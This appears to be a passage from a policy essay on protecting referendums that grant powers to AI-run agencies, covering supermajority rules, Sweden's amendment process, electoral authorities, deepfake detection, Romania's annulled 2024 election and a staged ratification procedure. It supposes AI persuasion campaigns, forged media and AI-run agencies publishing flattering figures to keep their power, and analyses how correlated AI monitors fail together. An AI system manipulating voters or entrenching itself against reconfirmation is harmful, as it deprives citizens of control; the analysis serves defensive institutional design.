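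In November 2026, Sweden's new Riksdag passed all seven packages of constitutional amendments that had been awaiting a second decision before the September election. This is consistent with a high correlation between the two decisions but doesn't measure it, because proposals with overwhelming support would pass twice anyway. In *Political Consensus in the Balance* (2025), Mikael Ruotsi, a constitutional lawyer at Uppsala University, notes that Swedish governments have traditionally sought broad agreement before amending the constitution. The second decision may discourage proposals with narrow support more than it defeats them.

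Sweden's interval can also be short. The Riksdag first approved a package on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association on 20 May 2026 and gave final approval on 11 November, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). An election is a poor test of any one amendment because voters are also choosing a government. A third of the Riksdag's members can require a referendum on the amendment alongside the election. When the Sweden Democrats requested one in October 2025, they got 70 of the 117 votes they needed, the Riksdag reported.

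The requirement for identical wording prevents a government from winning approval for one text and enacting another, as Ireland's government could do with its assembly's recommendations on care. But Ruotsi explains that a package approved whole in the first decision must also pass or fail whole in the second. A government could attach an unpopular power to a popular right, and the later vote could not separate them.

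Another approach is to let the power take effect and require voters to reconfirm it after, say, three years. Voters could then judge the AI-run agencies by their record, including how often the agencies wrongly stopped someone's benefit. The power should lapse unless voters renew it, since otherwise the government could keep it by not holding the second vote. But the agencies would already be operating by then, and a government could use them to publish flattering figures or time benefit payments to the campaign, making it more likely to win than it was the first time. Reconfirmation is safer if the original grant bars the agencies from any role in running the vote or producing the official evidence for it.

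### Status quo bias and minority vetoes

All these rules except the turnout quorum make the law harder to change than to keep, and a turnout quorum also leaves the law unchanged when a vote is invalid. Schwartzberg thinks democracies should presume that citizens' judgements have equal merit, and she objects that favouring existing law treats some citizens' judgements as worth more than others'. Under a 60% rule, for example, 40 no votes offset 60 yes votes, so each no vote has the weight of 1.5 yes votes.

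She also argues that the resulting veto often helps people who are already powerful. In the United States, senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill, to obstruct civil rights laws. The Equal Rights Amendment failed in 1982, three states short of the 38 it needed. Seven more votes across three state senates would have ratified it. According to *When Should the Majority Rule?*, supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of legislative minorities, but arguably not their rights.

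The political scientist Anthony McGann goes further and argues that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do. Suppose three groups that each vote as a block make up 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the electorate. Under majority rule, any two can pass a proposal, so the smallest group is as useful an ally as the others. Under a two-thirds rule, the only two groups that can pass a proposal together are the large ones, so the smallest group loses its bargaining power. McGann argues more broadly that losers under majority rule can win later by offering some of the winners better terms. A supermajority rule makes that harder, so people harmed by an existing law may be unable to change it.

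AI could help block a proposal as well as pass one. Suppose 62% of voters support a proposal after careful consideration, and an AI campaign against it reaches half the electorate and reduces support there by 10 points. Overall support falls to 57%, which is enough to pass under a simple majority but not under a 60% rule. The same rule that stops the AI-run agencies at 51% would let an equally strong campaign defeat a proposal most voters wanted. Limits on AI campaigning need to be as strict for the no side as for the yes side.

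Defenders of supermajorities reply that these rules treat the options unequally, not the voters. The mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, including treating all voters alike and treating both options alike. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a supermajority rule still treats all voters alike, since each has one vote. This is formally correct, but it answers Schwartzberg only in part, because people who benefit from the current law still gain an advantage over people who don't.

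### Higher thresholds for granting power than for withdrawing it

A better defence is that the two possible mistakes are not equally costly. Let $L_g$ be the harm from granting a power that voters would not support after due consideration, and $L_r$ the harm from refusing one that they would. To minimise expected harm, voters should grant the power only if the probability that it has considered majority support is greater than

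$$\frac{L_g}{L_g+L_r}.$$

If wrongly granting authority and wrongly refusing it are equally harmful, the required confidence is 50%. If a wrongful grant is three times as harmful, because the new authority can resist removal, it is 75%. These figures are levels of confidence, not shares of the vote, but a larger vote share does justify more confidence because manipulation is less likely to account for the whole majority.

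Schwartzberg accepts a version of this reasoning. She allows that a bias may be justified in jury decisions and for a limited set of rights that protect people's capacity for critical judgement. A standing power for AI-run agencies arguably belongs with these exceptions if it would let a government control what later voters know. But she prefers "complex-majoritarian" institutions, which would give citizens time to deliberate before a majority decides. Two majority votes separated by a citizens' assembly would fit that description without giving 40% of voters a veto.

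History offers some support for high thresholds at the founding of a state. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* notes that the United States Constitution needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states. The example is ambiguous, though, because amending the previous constitution had required all thirteen, so nine was a lower threshold than the one it replaced. This fits Schwartzberg's account of supermajorities as a way to escape the deadlock of unanimity.

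The rule should require 60% of the vote to grant or extend the agencies' power, but only a simple majority to withdraw it. If every change required 60%, then once the agencies existed, 41% of voters could keep them in power, and a manipulator would need to win only once.

Sweden recently adopted a similar rule for emergencies. From January 2027, a constitutional amendment will let the Riksdag give the government special powers in a serious peacetime crisis, but only by a qualified majority. The Riksdag can withdraw those powers at any time, according to its *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2026).

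From April 2027, Sweden's general rule for constitutional amendments will require at least half of all members for the first decision and at least two thirds for the second, whether an amendment grants power or limits it. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) records that at least 243 of the 349 members voted for this change, more than the 233 it will require for a second decision. The Sweden Democrats voted against it. Ruotsi reports that several critics wanted stricter rules only for the provisions most important to democracy, because a blanket rule also obstructs minor technical changes. The government replied that it is extremely difficult to decide which provisions deserve more protection.

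The same difficulty would arise with a rule for grants of power. A government could describe extending the agencies' authority as a technical update, or divide the extension into steps that each seemed too minor to need 60%. The original proposal should therefore list what the agencies may decide, and anything not on the list should count as a new grant. A court would still have to settle disputes about the list, and the government should not be able to use the disputed power until the court rules.

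## Independent electoral authorities

A 60% threshold or a second vote gives little protection if the government writes the question, pays for the official leaflet and chooses which complaints to investigate. Many countries give some or all of these jobs to an independent electoral authority. AI adds to its work, because someone has to spot a forged video in the last days of a campaign and someone has to decide afterwards whether the result can stand. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in 2024, and Romanians still dispute whether it had enough evidence.

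### Before the campaign starts

The UK's Electoral Commission advises parliament on the wording of a referendum question, after holding interviews and group discussions to find out how voters understand it. In 2013 it advised against "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" because the first three words encouraged a yes. The question on the ballot paper became "Should Scotland be an independent country?" The advice isn't binding, so a government with a majority could ignore it.

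Interviews can reveal a misleading question but can't measure how many votes it would move. To estimate that, an authority could show each of two wordings to a random half of a sample. With 1,200 people per wording, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, too wide to detect a 2-point shift that could decide the vote on AI-run agencies. Cutting the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 people per wording. Even then, a difference doesn't show which wording is fairer, so the authority should also ask people what a yes vote would do. If many think the power would expire after a year, the question needs rewriting.

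The authority can test its official leaflet in the same way and ask both campaigns to mark sentences they consider slanted. It can also register campaigners. In UK referendums, anyone who plans to spend more than £10,000 on campaigning must register. An authority could require registered campaigns to list their accounts and chatbots and to hand over the chatbots' instructions. Investigators could then concentrate on busy accounts that no campaign had declared.

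### Correcting rumours in advance

Some false claims are predictable, such as stories about dead people voting, so an authority can warn voters about them and explain why they are wrong before they spread. Psychologists call this prebunking. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can write this material. In the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, 5,432 registered US voters read an article or talked to a chatbot, both produced with GPT-4o. About half received material rebutting rumours about non-citizen voting or faulty voter rolls, and the rest received material on neutral election topics. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours.

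Prebunking reduced agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the control group. The difference was still 0.20 points after the election. Average agreement had started at 4.7, so most of the belief remained. Prebunking also raised confidence in the national count by 0.16 points, but that gain was no longer detectable after the election, when Republicans became much more confident because their candidate had won. Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as chatbots did, although the experiment could have missed a small difference because only about a tenth of participants read an article. An authority could reasonably start with articles, which are cheaper.

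People also became more sceptical of rumours on the topic they had not been warned about, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to misinformation. But all the rumours were false, so people who had just become more dismissive of fraud allegations would have given the same answers. Such dismissiveness would be dangerous in a referendum where the government might be cheating. Before using such material, an authority should test it on a mix of true and false allegations.

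### Monitoring forged media

During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a forged video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing. It urged her supporters not to vote. She won, but the video's effect on turnout is unknown. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK Electoral Commission, cited the video when he described a system for alerting candidates to serious deepfakes within three hours, which is roughly how long he thinks such content takes to go viral. The system does not identify who made the deepfakes, because that can take months.

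The Commission ran a pilot during local elections in May 2026. AI analysed about three million posts and flagged 147, and staff referred ten of those to platforms or the police. Only about one flag in 15 led to a referral, but reading 147 posts is manageable. The number of forgeries the system missed is harder to determine. If staff checked 3,000 random unflagged posts and found no forgeries, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 forgeries in three million posts. A better test would be to secretly add 100 known forgeries to the data and count how many the system flags.

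Coordinated accounts are harder to identify from posts alone, because real supporters also copy each other's slogans. Login and payment records would be better evidence, but platforms hold them. Rangarajan also believes the Commission has detected "algorithmic bias" on at least one platform, meaning that the platform changed whose posts it recommended at election time. He said UK law offers no remedy for this, and he doubts that the Commission is the right body to monitor social media on a large scale.

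### What three authorities can order

The UK, Ireland and Brazil give their authorities very different powers over AI content.

| Authority | Powers over AI content | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Electoral Commission | Enforces rules on labelling campaign material; can alert candidates and refer posts to platforms or police | Pilot in May 2026 led to ten referrals; three-hour alerts in development |
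| Ireland's Electoral Commission | Informs voters; a 2022 law provides for removal and correction orders, but Ireland had not brought them into force when it voted in June 2024 | Forged withdrawal video in October 2025; platforms acted on only a small share of the posts that researchers flagged |
| Brazil's Superior Electoral Court | Bans deepfakes in campaigns, requires labels on other AI content and can order removal within hours; offending candidates can lose their registration or office | No national election in 2025; the October 2026 presidential election was the first under the deepfake ban |

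Brazil's court can act fastest, because it writes detailed election rules, runs the vote and judges the disputes. Under rules it adopted in 2022, it can extend a removal order to identical copies without waiting for a new complaint. That would help against a forgery spreading through thousands of accounts, but the same judges could also suppress a true accusation within hours.

The heads of other authorities have asked for narrower powers. Australia's electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that AI "amplifies and accelerates existing threats to electoral integrity". According to AAP's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026), his commission can stop misleading content only if it concerns how to cast a vote. It could act on a deepfake of a minister giving false instructions for filling in the ballot paper, but not on a deepfake of the prime minister handing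 over a bag of cash. Pope suggested a legal duty to label deepfakes and warned that a complete ban might breach Australia's implied freedom of political communication.

In November, Canada's chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, asked for labels that distinguish official information from AI-generated material, according to The Canadian Press' *Elections chief issues warning about AI's influence on voters* (2026). These categories will overlap if authorities use AI to write official information, as the prebunking experiment suggests they could. A label verifying who issued a message would be more useful than one showing how it was written.

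### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. Polls two weeks earlier had put him at about 3%. Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result, alleging campaign finance violations and deception of voters. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified notes from the intelligence services. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election. As many as 37,000 people had already voted abroad by then, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2024).

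The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, $381,000 in payments from a single user to people who promoted Georgescu, and more than 85,000 cyber-attacks on election systems. But Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, had paid for one of the hashtag campaigns in the notes. In Brussels Signal (2025), the analyst Gabriel Elefteriu said the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference.

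The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the Romanian Constitutional Court's three main findings, none of which depended on Russian involvement. First, platform algorithms had promoted one candidate aggressively, and his opaque use of digital technology and AI had put the others at a disadvantage. Second, his campaign material lacked the legally required labels, which misled voters about what they were watching. Third, he had declared no spending, although a campaign of that size obviously cost money. The judges concluded that these violations had distorted the vote, but did not estimate how many votes had changed as a result. Although the court mentioned AI, the evidence mostly concerned paid promotion, coordinated accounts and recommendation algorithms rather than forged media.

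Critics objected to the procedure as well as the evidence. The court had reversed its decision after four days and acted without a new complaint. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, called the ruling "extreme and deeply concerning". Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he'd had no chance to answer the accusations. The European court rejected his case in February 2025, mainly because the right to free elections he relied on covers legislatures and not a presidency like Romania's. It did not rule on whether the evidence was good enough.

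Pieńkowski (2024) noted in *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania’s Presidential Election* that the ruling restarted the election from candidate registration and did not bar Georgescu. The electoral bureau rejected his new candidacy in March 2025, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round in May, but Nicușor Dan won the run-off and took office that month.

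The rerun elected a president but did not settle the dispute. Romania still has no official report on the annulment, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026), and Dan has suggested there may never be a separate one (Elbers, *2024*, 2026). In late November 2026, Dan said that the annulment was not directly based on Russian interference, but that this did not mean Russia had not tried to interfere (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări*, 2026). Because clear evidence is lacking, each camp has settled on its own explanation, according to Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026).

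Dan's office had defended the ruling a few days earlier. It conceded that the court's evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling" but said that later checks had confirmed it (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). It also argued that the court did not need to measure the campaign's effect, because a rise from 3% to 23% in two weeks made it evident. But that rise could also have come from lawful popularity on TikTok, or from polls that had missed the candidate's supporters, so it was a reason to investigate but does not show that the violations caused it.

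### The Venice Commission's standard

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission when a court may cancel an election. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) declines to judge the Romanian facts but sets out general conditions:

- Cancellation is a last resort, and it must do less harm than accepting the flawed result.
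- The court must establish significant violations of the law, and there must be "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. Proof that the violations changed the outcome is not necessary.
- A court that acts on its own initiative needs a clear legal basis and must itself show why the violations may have affected the outcome.
- The people affected must be able to submit evidence and arguments.
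- The decision must identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and cannot rest solely on classified intelligence.

In *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, Romania Insider inferred that the ruling had breached most of these principles. The inference is understandable, because the court heard no challenge from Georgescu before ruling, and the notes it relied on had been secret until two days earlier. Declassification let the public read the notes but did not give anyone time to test them.

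The Venice Commission also distinguishes what a campaign says from how it pays for and distributes its message. Political statements are mostly protected speech, and the Commission finds it hard to see how their content could justify annulling an election. Hidden funding and unlabelled advertising are different because they break rules that apply to everyone, but a candidate's success online is not in itself a violation.

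### How much proof should cancel a vote

Faults in the count are easier to judge than a hidden TikTok campaign, because nobody can count the votes that such a campaign changed. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential run-off of May 2016 after finding irregularities that affected about 78,000 postal votes, more than twice the winning margin of about 31,000. The court found no evidence of deliberate fraud, but enough votes were affected that the irregularities could have changed the result.

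Countries deal with this uncertainty differently. According to the Venice Commission, Norway and Romania appear to require that violations more likely than not affected the result, while Estonia and Mexico accept a possibility. The weaker test is too easy to meet when a result is close. In Romania, fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so almost any violation might have changed who joined Georgescu in the run-off. But Georgescu himself would have had to lose about a sixth of his votes to miss the run-off, assuming the voters he gained unlawfully would otherwise have stayed at home.

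A similar calculation could help a court to judge a referendum. Suppose the proposal for AI-run agencies passes with 51%, and investigators find that the yes campaign used forged recordings. If the recordings reached a share $c$ of voters, they could have produced the majority only if they shifted the yes share among those voters by at least

$$\frac{51-50}{c} \text{ points}.$$

| Share of voters reached | Shift needed to explain the majority |
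|---|---|
| 2% | 50 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 30% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 2 points |

A court could dismiss the first case, because no experiment has found an effect near 50 points. At 10%, the necessary shift is about as large as the average effect of a persuasive AI conversation on agreement, and a recording that people half watch on their phones is unlikely to have that large an effect. At 30% or more, the doubt is serious. The calculation can rule out an effect large enough to matter, but it can't prove that one occurred.

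Annulment should therefore also require a serious breach of a rule that existed before the campaign, and evidence that both sides have been able to challenge. An unlabelled advertisement that reached 50% of voters should not be enough by itself, because a labelled version might have had the same effect. A forged recording is a stronger reason to annul because it has no lawful version. A court could reasonably annul a vote to grant a standing power on less certainty than it would need to remove an elected parliament, because the existing arrangements would continue until a second vote.

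This rule would let opponents sabotage a proposal. If they expected to lose, they could pay for fake accounts that support the yes side, then "discover" them after the vote. The National Liberal hashtag campaign shows how badly investigators can misjudge who is behind a campaign, though it was not necessarily a trick of this kind. Annulment should lead to a new vote, never to automatic rejection, so that saboteurs would gain only a delay. The Venice Commission adds that the authorities must fix the original problem before the new vote. If the government made the forgeries, it should not be able to run the second campaign with the same staff and budget.

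Romania's court had only days to decide, but a court reviewing a referendum on a standing power could have longer. The authority supervising the referendum could certify the count, send evidence of manipulation to the court and keep the power suspended until the court rules. The certificate would confirm only that officials had counted the votes correctly. In the UK, the Electoral Commission's chair normally certifies the national result of a referendum, so having judges rule on manipulation would also prevent the Commission from ruling on its own failures.

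### Protecting the authority from capture

A government that wants new powers has an interest in who supervises the vote. Romania's parliament chooses six of the Constitutional Court's nine judges, and the president chooses the other three. After the annulment, supporters of Elena Lasconi, who had come second, suggested that the court had acted to help the largest party in parliament, OSW reported. Such a suspicion can damage trust even without proof. In the UK, the Elections Act 2022 allowed ministers to draw up a statement of priorities, which the Electoral Commission must take into account once parliament approves it.

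Appointments that need opposition support, single terms longer than a parliament's, and a budget fixed before the government calls the referendum would help keep the authority independent. Opposition parties could block every appointment, so members should stay in office until parliament agrees on a successor. The authority must also protect its own systems. Rangarajan said that the UK Commission faces 30,000 to 40,000 cyber-attacks a month. The company that sells the authority monitoring software should have no stake in the result, and neither should the supplier of an AI mediator.

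### Getting data from platforms

Only platforms can tell a court how many people saw a forgery, which it needs to know for the calculation above. They may be slow to provide this figure, or may have caused the problem themselves by changing their recommendations. The Venice Commission wants states to require platforms to disclose political advertisers and to commission independent audits of the algorithms used in campaigns. Platforms should have to preserve records from the day the government announces the vote. Fines may come too late to help, so the authority should make platforms supply a trial set of data before the campaign starts.

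An electoral authority can collect some evidence without operators' records. Volunteers could share what appears in their feeds, and test accounts with identical histories could reveal a sudden change in recommendations. Neither method would reveal private conversations with campaign chatbots, so the authority would need the operators' records for those.

### When the detector is wrong

If the UK pilot's system had removed posts automatically, it would have taken down 137 that staff did not think worth referring. It could be worse for an authority to declare that a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe is fake, because the minister would escape and voters would have less reason to believe later warnings.

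The authority often doesn't need to determine whether software made a video. To expose the Irish forgery, officials only had to establish that Connolly was still a candidate and that the election was going ahead. If a disputed recording can't be checked so easily, the authority should publish what it knows, including the error rate of any detection software it used on recent forgeries, and say that it is unsure. It could also ask a second laboratory to examine the original file with different software.

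### Keeping the referee from becoming a censor

Pope told the committee that the more his commission has to judge, the greater the risk that people will challenge its impartiality. Rangarajan said that the UK Commission should not settle arguments between candidates. Under their approach, an authority would correct a false polling date but stay out of a dispute about whether AI-run agencies would save money. It would therefore not address many of the claims that could mislead voters about the proposal, so both campaigns need a way to answer each other.

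Forgeries of real people fall between these cases. An authority could have the power to label them and attach a correction, while only a court could order their removal. Satire would need an exemption. Every order should be public, with reasons and a right of appeal within a day, because winning an appeal after the vote does little for the person silenced.

Publishing the orders would also let outsiders check for bias. After the vote, reviewers could judge a sample of the complaints again, with the names of the campaigns removed. Suppose the authority had acted on 60 of 100 complaints against the no campaign and 30 of 100 against the yes campaign. The difference alone would not prove bias, because the no campaign might have broken more rules. But if the reviewers would have acted on 45 complaints against each campaign, that would strongly suggest the authority had favored the yes campaign.

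## Combining the safeguards in one ratification procedure

An electoral authority can only enforce the rules it has, and someone has to choose those rules. If a government chooses them after it knows the question, it can pick rules that favour its side. Asking voters to approve the rules first doesn't remove the problem, because that vote needs rules too. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* (2026), a note in the Texas Law Review, raises the same regress problem about the ratification of the United States Constitution.

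### Rules chosen after the question

In November 2026, North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah voted on whether some future constitutional amendments should need 60% of the vote to pass. All three proposals lost by double-digit margins (Sabino, 2026, *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*). North Dakota's lost by about 56% to 44% (KFGO, 2026, *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution*). Californians also rejected a two-thirds rule for local taxes that fund specific services (Yu, 2026, *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*). Sabino describes such proposals as part of a longer campaign, mostly in Republican-run states, in which lawmakers responded to popular votes on abortion rights and public health insurance by making ballot measures harder to pass. Voters have reason to distrust a 60% rule proposed by politicians who have just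 lost under the old rule, even though the new one may be sensible.

If 51% of voters can adopt a rule requiring 60% approval, they can block a later majority of 59%. A proposal to set a threshold should therefore have to meet that threshold itself.

Governments can also change who runs the vote. In April 2022, after Tunisia's president had dissolved parliament, a decree amended the law on the electoral authority shortly before a constitutional referendum, according to The Maghreb Times' *The organization of a credible constitutional referendum is not realistic*. In its *Urgent Opinion on the Draft Law on the Referendum*, the Venice Commission regretted that Serbia had begun revising its referendum law only when a constitutional referendum was imminent.

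The Venice Commission's code rejects rules written for a single referendum. It also says that changes to fundamental rules should not apply for a year, unless those rules are in the constitution. The Commission makes this exception because a government usually can't amend the constitution without the opposition's agreement. A government could still get around the one-year delay by planning the AI-run agencies two years ahead and writing the rules first.

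### Why the rules should come first

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has made the best-known case for a demanding, multi-stage procedure. His *We the People* distinguishes everyday decisions by a government from rare decisions by the people. Before a movement can claim to speak for the people, it must persuade an extraordinary number of citizens to take its proposal seriously, give opponents a fair chance to organise, and keep majority support as the debate continues. After the United Kingdom voted 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, Ackerman argued that a second referendum should be held two years later, when voters could see the actual terms. His speech, published in Prospect as *Britain at the constitutional crossroads* (2016), also proposed a national holiday for discussion, an idea he had developed with James Fishkin. Neighbours would watch a televised debate, list the unanswered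 questions in groups of 15, and put them to local campaigners in meetings of 400. Rose's *Voting once or voting twice* also calls for a second referendum whenever voters approve a principle before anyone has written the detailed plan.

Ackerman's main example, however, did not follow rules fixed in advance. The Philadelphia Convention of 1787 dropped the requirement that all thirteen states agree and declared that special conventions in nine would be enough. Ackerman (1984), in *The Storrs Lectures*, calls this "plainly an extra-legal assertion of democratic authority". Barnett, in *We the People: Each and Every One*, objects that, in Ackerman's account, no two informal amendments come about in quite the same way. Whittington, in *From Democratic Dualism to Political Realism*, argues that under the theory the constitution ends up meaning whatever powerful officials declare it to mean. These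 objections are serious for a ratification because, if people can recognise a valid procedure only afterwards, the winners will decide whether it was valid. Ackerman's three conditions are worth keeping, but they belong in a written procedure adopted beforehand.

Written rules may not hold either. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* compares assemblies that wrote constitutions and finds that they often ignored their instructions. The French assembly of 1789 disregarded constituents' instructions on voting procedures and the king's veto. West Germany's framers persuaded the occupying powers to accept ratification by state legislatures instead of a referendum. People call such an assembly because the existing regime is flawed, so its members see little reason to obey it. A ratification procedure therefore needs an outside enforcer, such as a court that can suspend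 the new power.

Elster also found that bodies drafting a constitution tend to give themselves an important role in it. The parliaments that drafted Poland's constitution of 1921 and France's of 1946 strengthened parliament and weakened the executive. To weaken short-term and partisan motives, he recommends using specially elected assemblies instead of ordinary legislatures and delaying when a new constitution takes effect.

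The same delay would help with the regress. Parliament could adopt a ratification procedure under the existing amendment rules but have it apply only after the next election. Someone still has to choose the procedure, but they have less to gain from rigging it because no party knows yet whether it will be seeking new powers or resisting them.

### One full sequence

Suppose the constitution already contains the following procedure when the government proposes the AI-run agencies.

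1. *Question, months 1 and 2.* The electoral authority tests the wording and can correct it. It splits the proposal if unrelated measures are attached.
2. *Assembly, months 3 to 6.* A hundred citizens chosen by lot specify which decisions the agencies may take and how parliament can withdraw the power. They can return the proposal to the government once, but cannot veto it.
3. *Opposed advocates, month 6.* AI systems briefed by the yes and no campaigns argue over each disputed fact. Members vote on the facts privately, and the authority publishes the transcripts and counts. Members then say whether the final text reflects their recommendations.
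4. *Limited campaign, months 7 to 10.* Both sides face the same spending limits and must disclose the purpose of their chatbots. The authority publishes warnings about AI persuasion.
5. *Delay, also months 7 to 10.* The final text cannot change for four months before the vote. Shortly before the vote, every household receives each side's reply to the other's main claims.
6. *Deliberative poll, month 10.* A separate team measures considered opinion among 2,400 people and publishes the result and the participants' reasons.
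7. *Vote, end of month 10.* The proposal needs 60%. The power stays suspended while a court hears challenges.
8. *Reconfirmation, three years later.* The power lapses unless a simple majority renews it. The agencies have no part in running this vote.

The assembly finishes before the campaign starts, so nobody can win support for one text and then enact another. The poll comes late enough to reflect most of the campaign's effect.

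The original campaign, which produced 51%, would fail at the 60% threshold. A stronger one shows why the stages need each other. If it reached 60% of voters, converted 48% of the opponents among them (the AI's rate in the contests with human experts) and lost no supporters, the yes share would be

$$46 + 0.6 \times 54 \times 0.48 = 61.6\%.$$

The proposal would pass with the threshold alone. If disclosure and warnings halved the number of conversions, the proposal would get 53.8%, which is still enough to pass under a simple majority. It fails only when disclosure and warnings are combined with the threshold.

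### What each safeguard covers

In the table, "stops" means a safeguard defeats the attack when it works as designed. "Slows" means it makes the attack harder to carry out or easier to detect, and "misses" means it does little against the attack.

| Safeguard | Changing beliefs | Faking participants | Controlling the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested question | Misses | Misses | Stops leading wording |
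| Assembly | Slows | Stops invented members | Slows |
| Opposed advocates | Slows | Misses | Misses |
| Limited campaign | Slows | Slows | Misses |
| Delay | Slows | Slows | Misses |
| Deliberative poll | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| 60% threshold | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Reconfirmation | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Independent authority | Slows | Slows | Slows |

No safeguard stops AI from changing people's beliefs, which is reasonable, since campaigns are supposed to persuade. The last column is the most worrying because whoever controls the procedure can disable the other safeguards by choosing the assembly's witnesses, the monitoring software or the team that runs the poll.

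### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a manipulated proposal has a 50% chance of getting past each of four safeguards. If they fail independently, it gets past all four only 6% of the time. Now add a 20% chance of a common fault that disables all of them. The chance of getting through becomes

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^4 = 25\%.$$

A fifth independent safeguard, equally vulnerable to the common fault, would lower this only to 22.5%, while halving the chance of the common fault would lower it to about 16%. Organisers who already have several safeguards should therefore look for what those safeguards have in common before adding another.

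**One AI developer.** The same company's model might summarise evidence for the assembly, argue for a campaign, moderate the poll and search for forgeries. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimate how much independent information $N$ agents provide when their errors have a correlation of $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

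Ten agents running on one model had a correlation of 0.70 and were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents running on models from different families had a correlation of 0.40 and were equivalent to about 2.2. By the same formula, four tools on one model would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent tools, and four on models from different families to about 1.8.

Those were small open models choosing between two answers, but larger models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random. More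 accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) cautions that whether models agree too much depends on the analyst's choice of baseline, since some questions are difficult for every model. This choice matters less to an organiser, because a forgery that fools every tool gets through whatever the reason. Organisers could measure this danger directly in the test with planted forgeries by counting how many escape every tool.

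If the prime minister appoints the assembly's chair, the polling team and the head of the electoral authority, three apparently separate checks depend on one person. Judges could appoint the chair instead, and government and opposition could jointly choose the polling team. The Venice Commission says that whoever appoints members of an electoral commission must not be able to dismiss them at will. Dividing the appointments takes longer, and the different bodies may disagree in public, but that can also warn voters that something is wrong.

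Assembly members, experts, journalists and AI models rely on much of the same public material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists this overlap as one probable cause of the models' shared errors. A false figure for the cost of human officials, planted online a year in advance, could reach the assembly's briefing, both AI advocates and the chatbots voters use at home. Hiring another developer or polling team would not fix this, so organisers need evidence from outside that material, such as audited accounts and testimony from people who handle benefit claims.

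### An honest proposal with 55% support

Suppose 55% of voters would support the agencies after due consideration, and nobody manipulates the vote. If the assembly had a veto by simple majority, it would fail to back the proposal about 18% of the time because of chance in who was selected. In this sequence it has no veto, so the proposal goes forward. The deliberative poll has a margin of error of about 2.5 points after allowing for group discussion, so it would normally show a clear majority. The proposal then gets 55% of the vote and fails because the threshold is 60%. This false rejection would happen every time, even with every stage working as intended.

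In November 2026, a Florida amendment to enlarge the state's rainy day fund fell less than a point short of the 60% it needed to pass, according to Venkatasubban (2026), in *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote*. Nobody measured voters' considered opinion, so we can't tell whether this was a false rejection.

Disclosure rules and warnings add to the risk of false rejection because they may also weaken accurate arguments. But if the campaign limits reliably held the effect of manipulation to 4 points, a threshold of 54% would be enough to offset it, and the honest proposal would pass. Hidden accounts make it hard to guarantee that the limits would keep the effect that small.

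A second vote would be safer. If a proposal gets between 50% and 60% of the vote, voters could decide it by simple majority a year later, provided the deliberative poll had found more than 52.5% support. A proposal with 55% considered support would qualify about 97% of the time, and one with 46% almost never would. This gives campaigns a stronger reason to bias the poll, so two teams with different briefings should run it. The poll also fails if its participants still believe the campaign's false claims after deliberating. But voters keep the final decision, and the honest proposal is delayed by a year rather than rejected.

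### Matching the procedure to the decision

Ten months of preparation and a second campaign three years later would be excessive for most decisions. The full sequence suits changes that later voters would struggle to undo. A law can be hard to undo because it weakens the people who would repeal it, because the institutions it replaced no longer exist, or because its harm continues after repeal.

| Proposal | How voters could undo it | Suitable procedure |
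|---|---|---|
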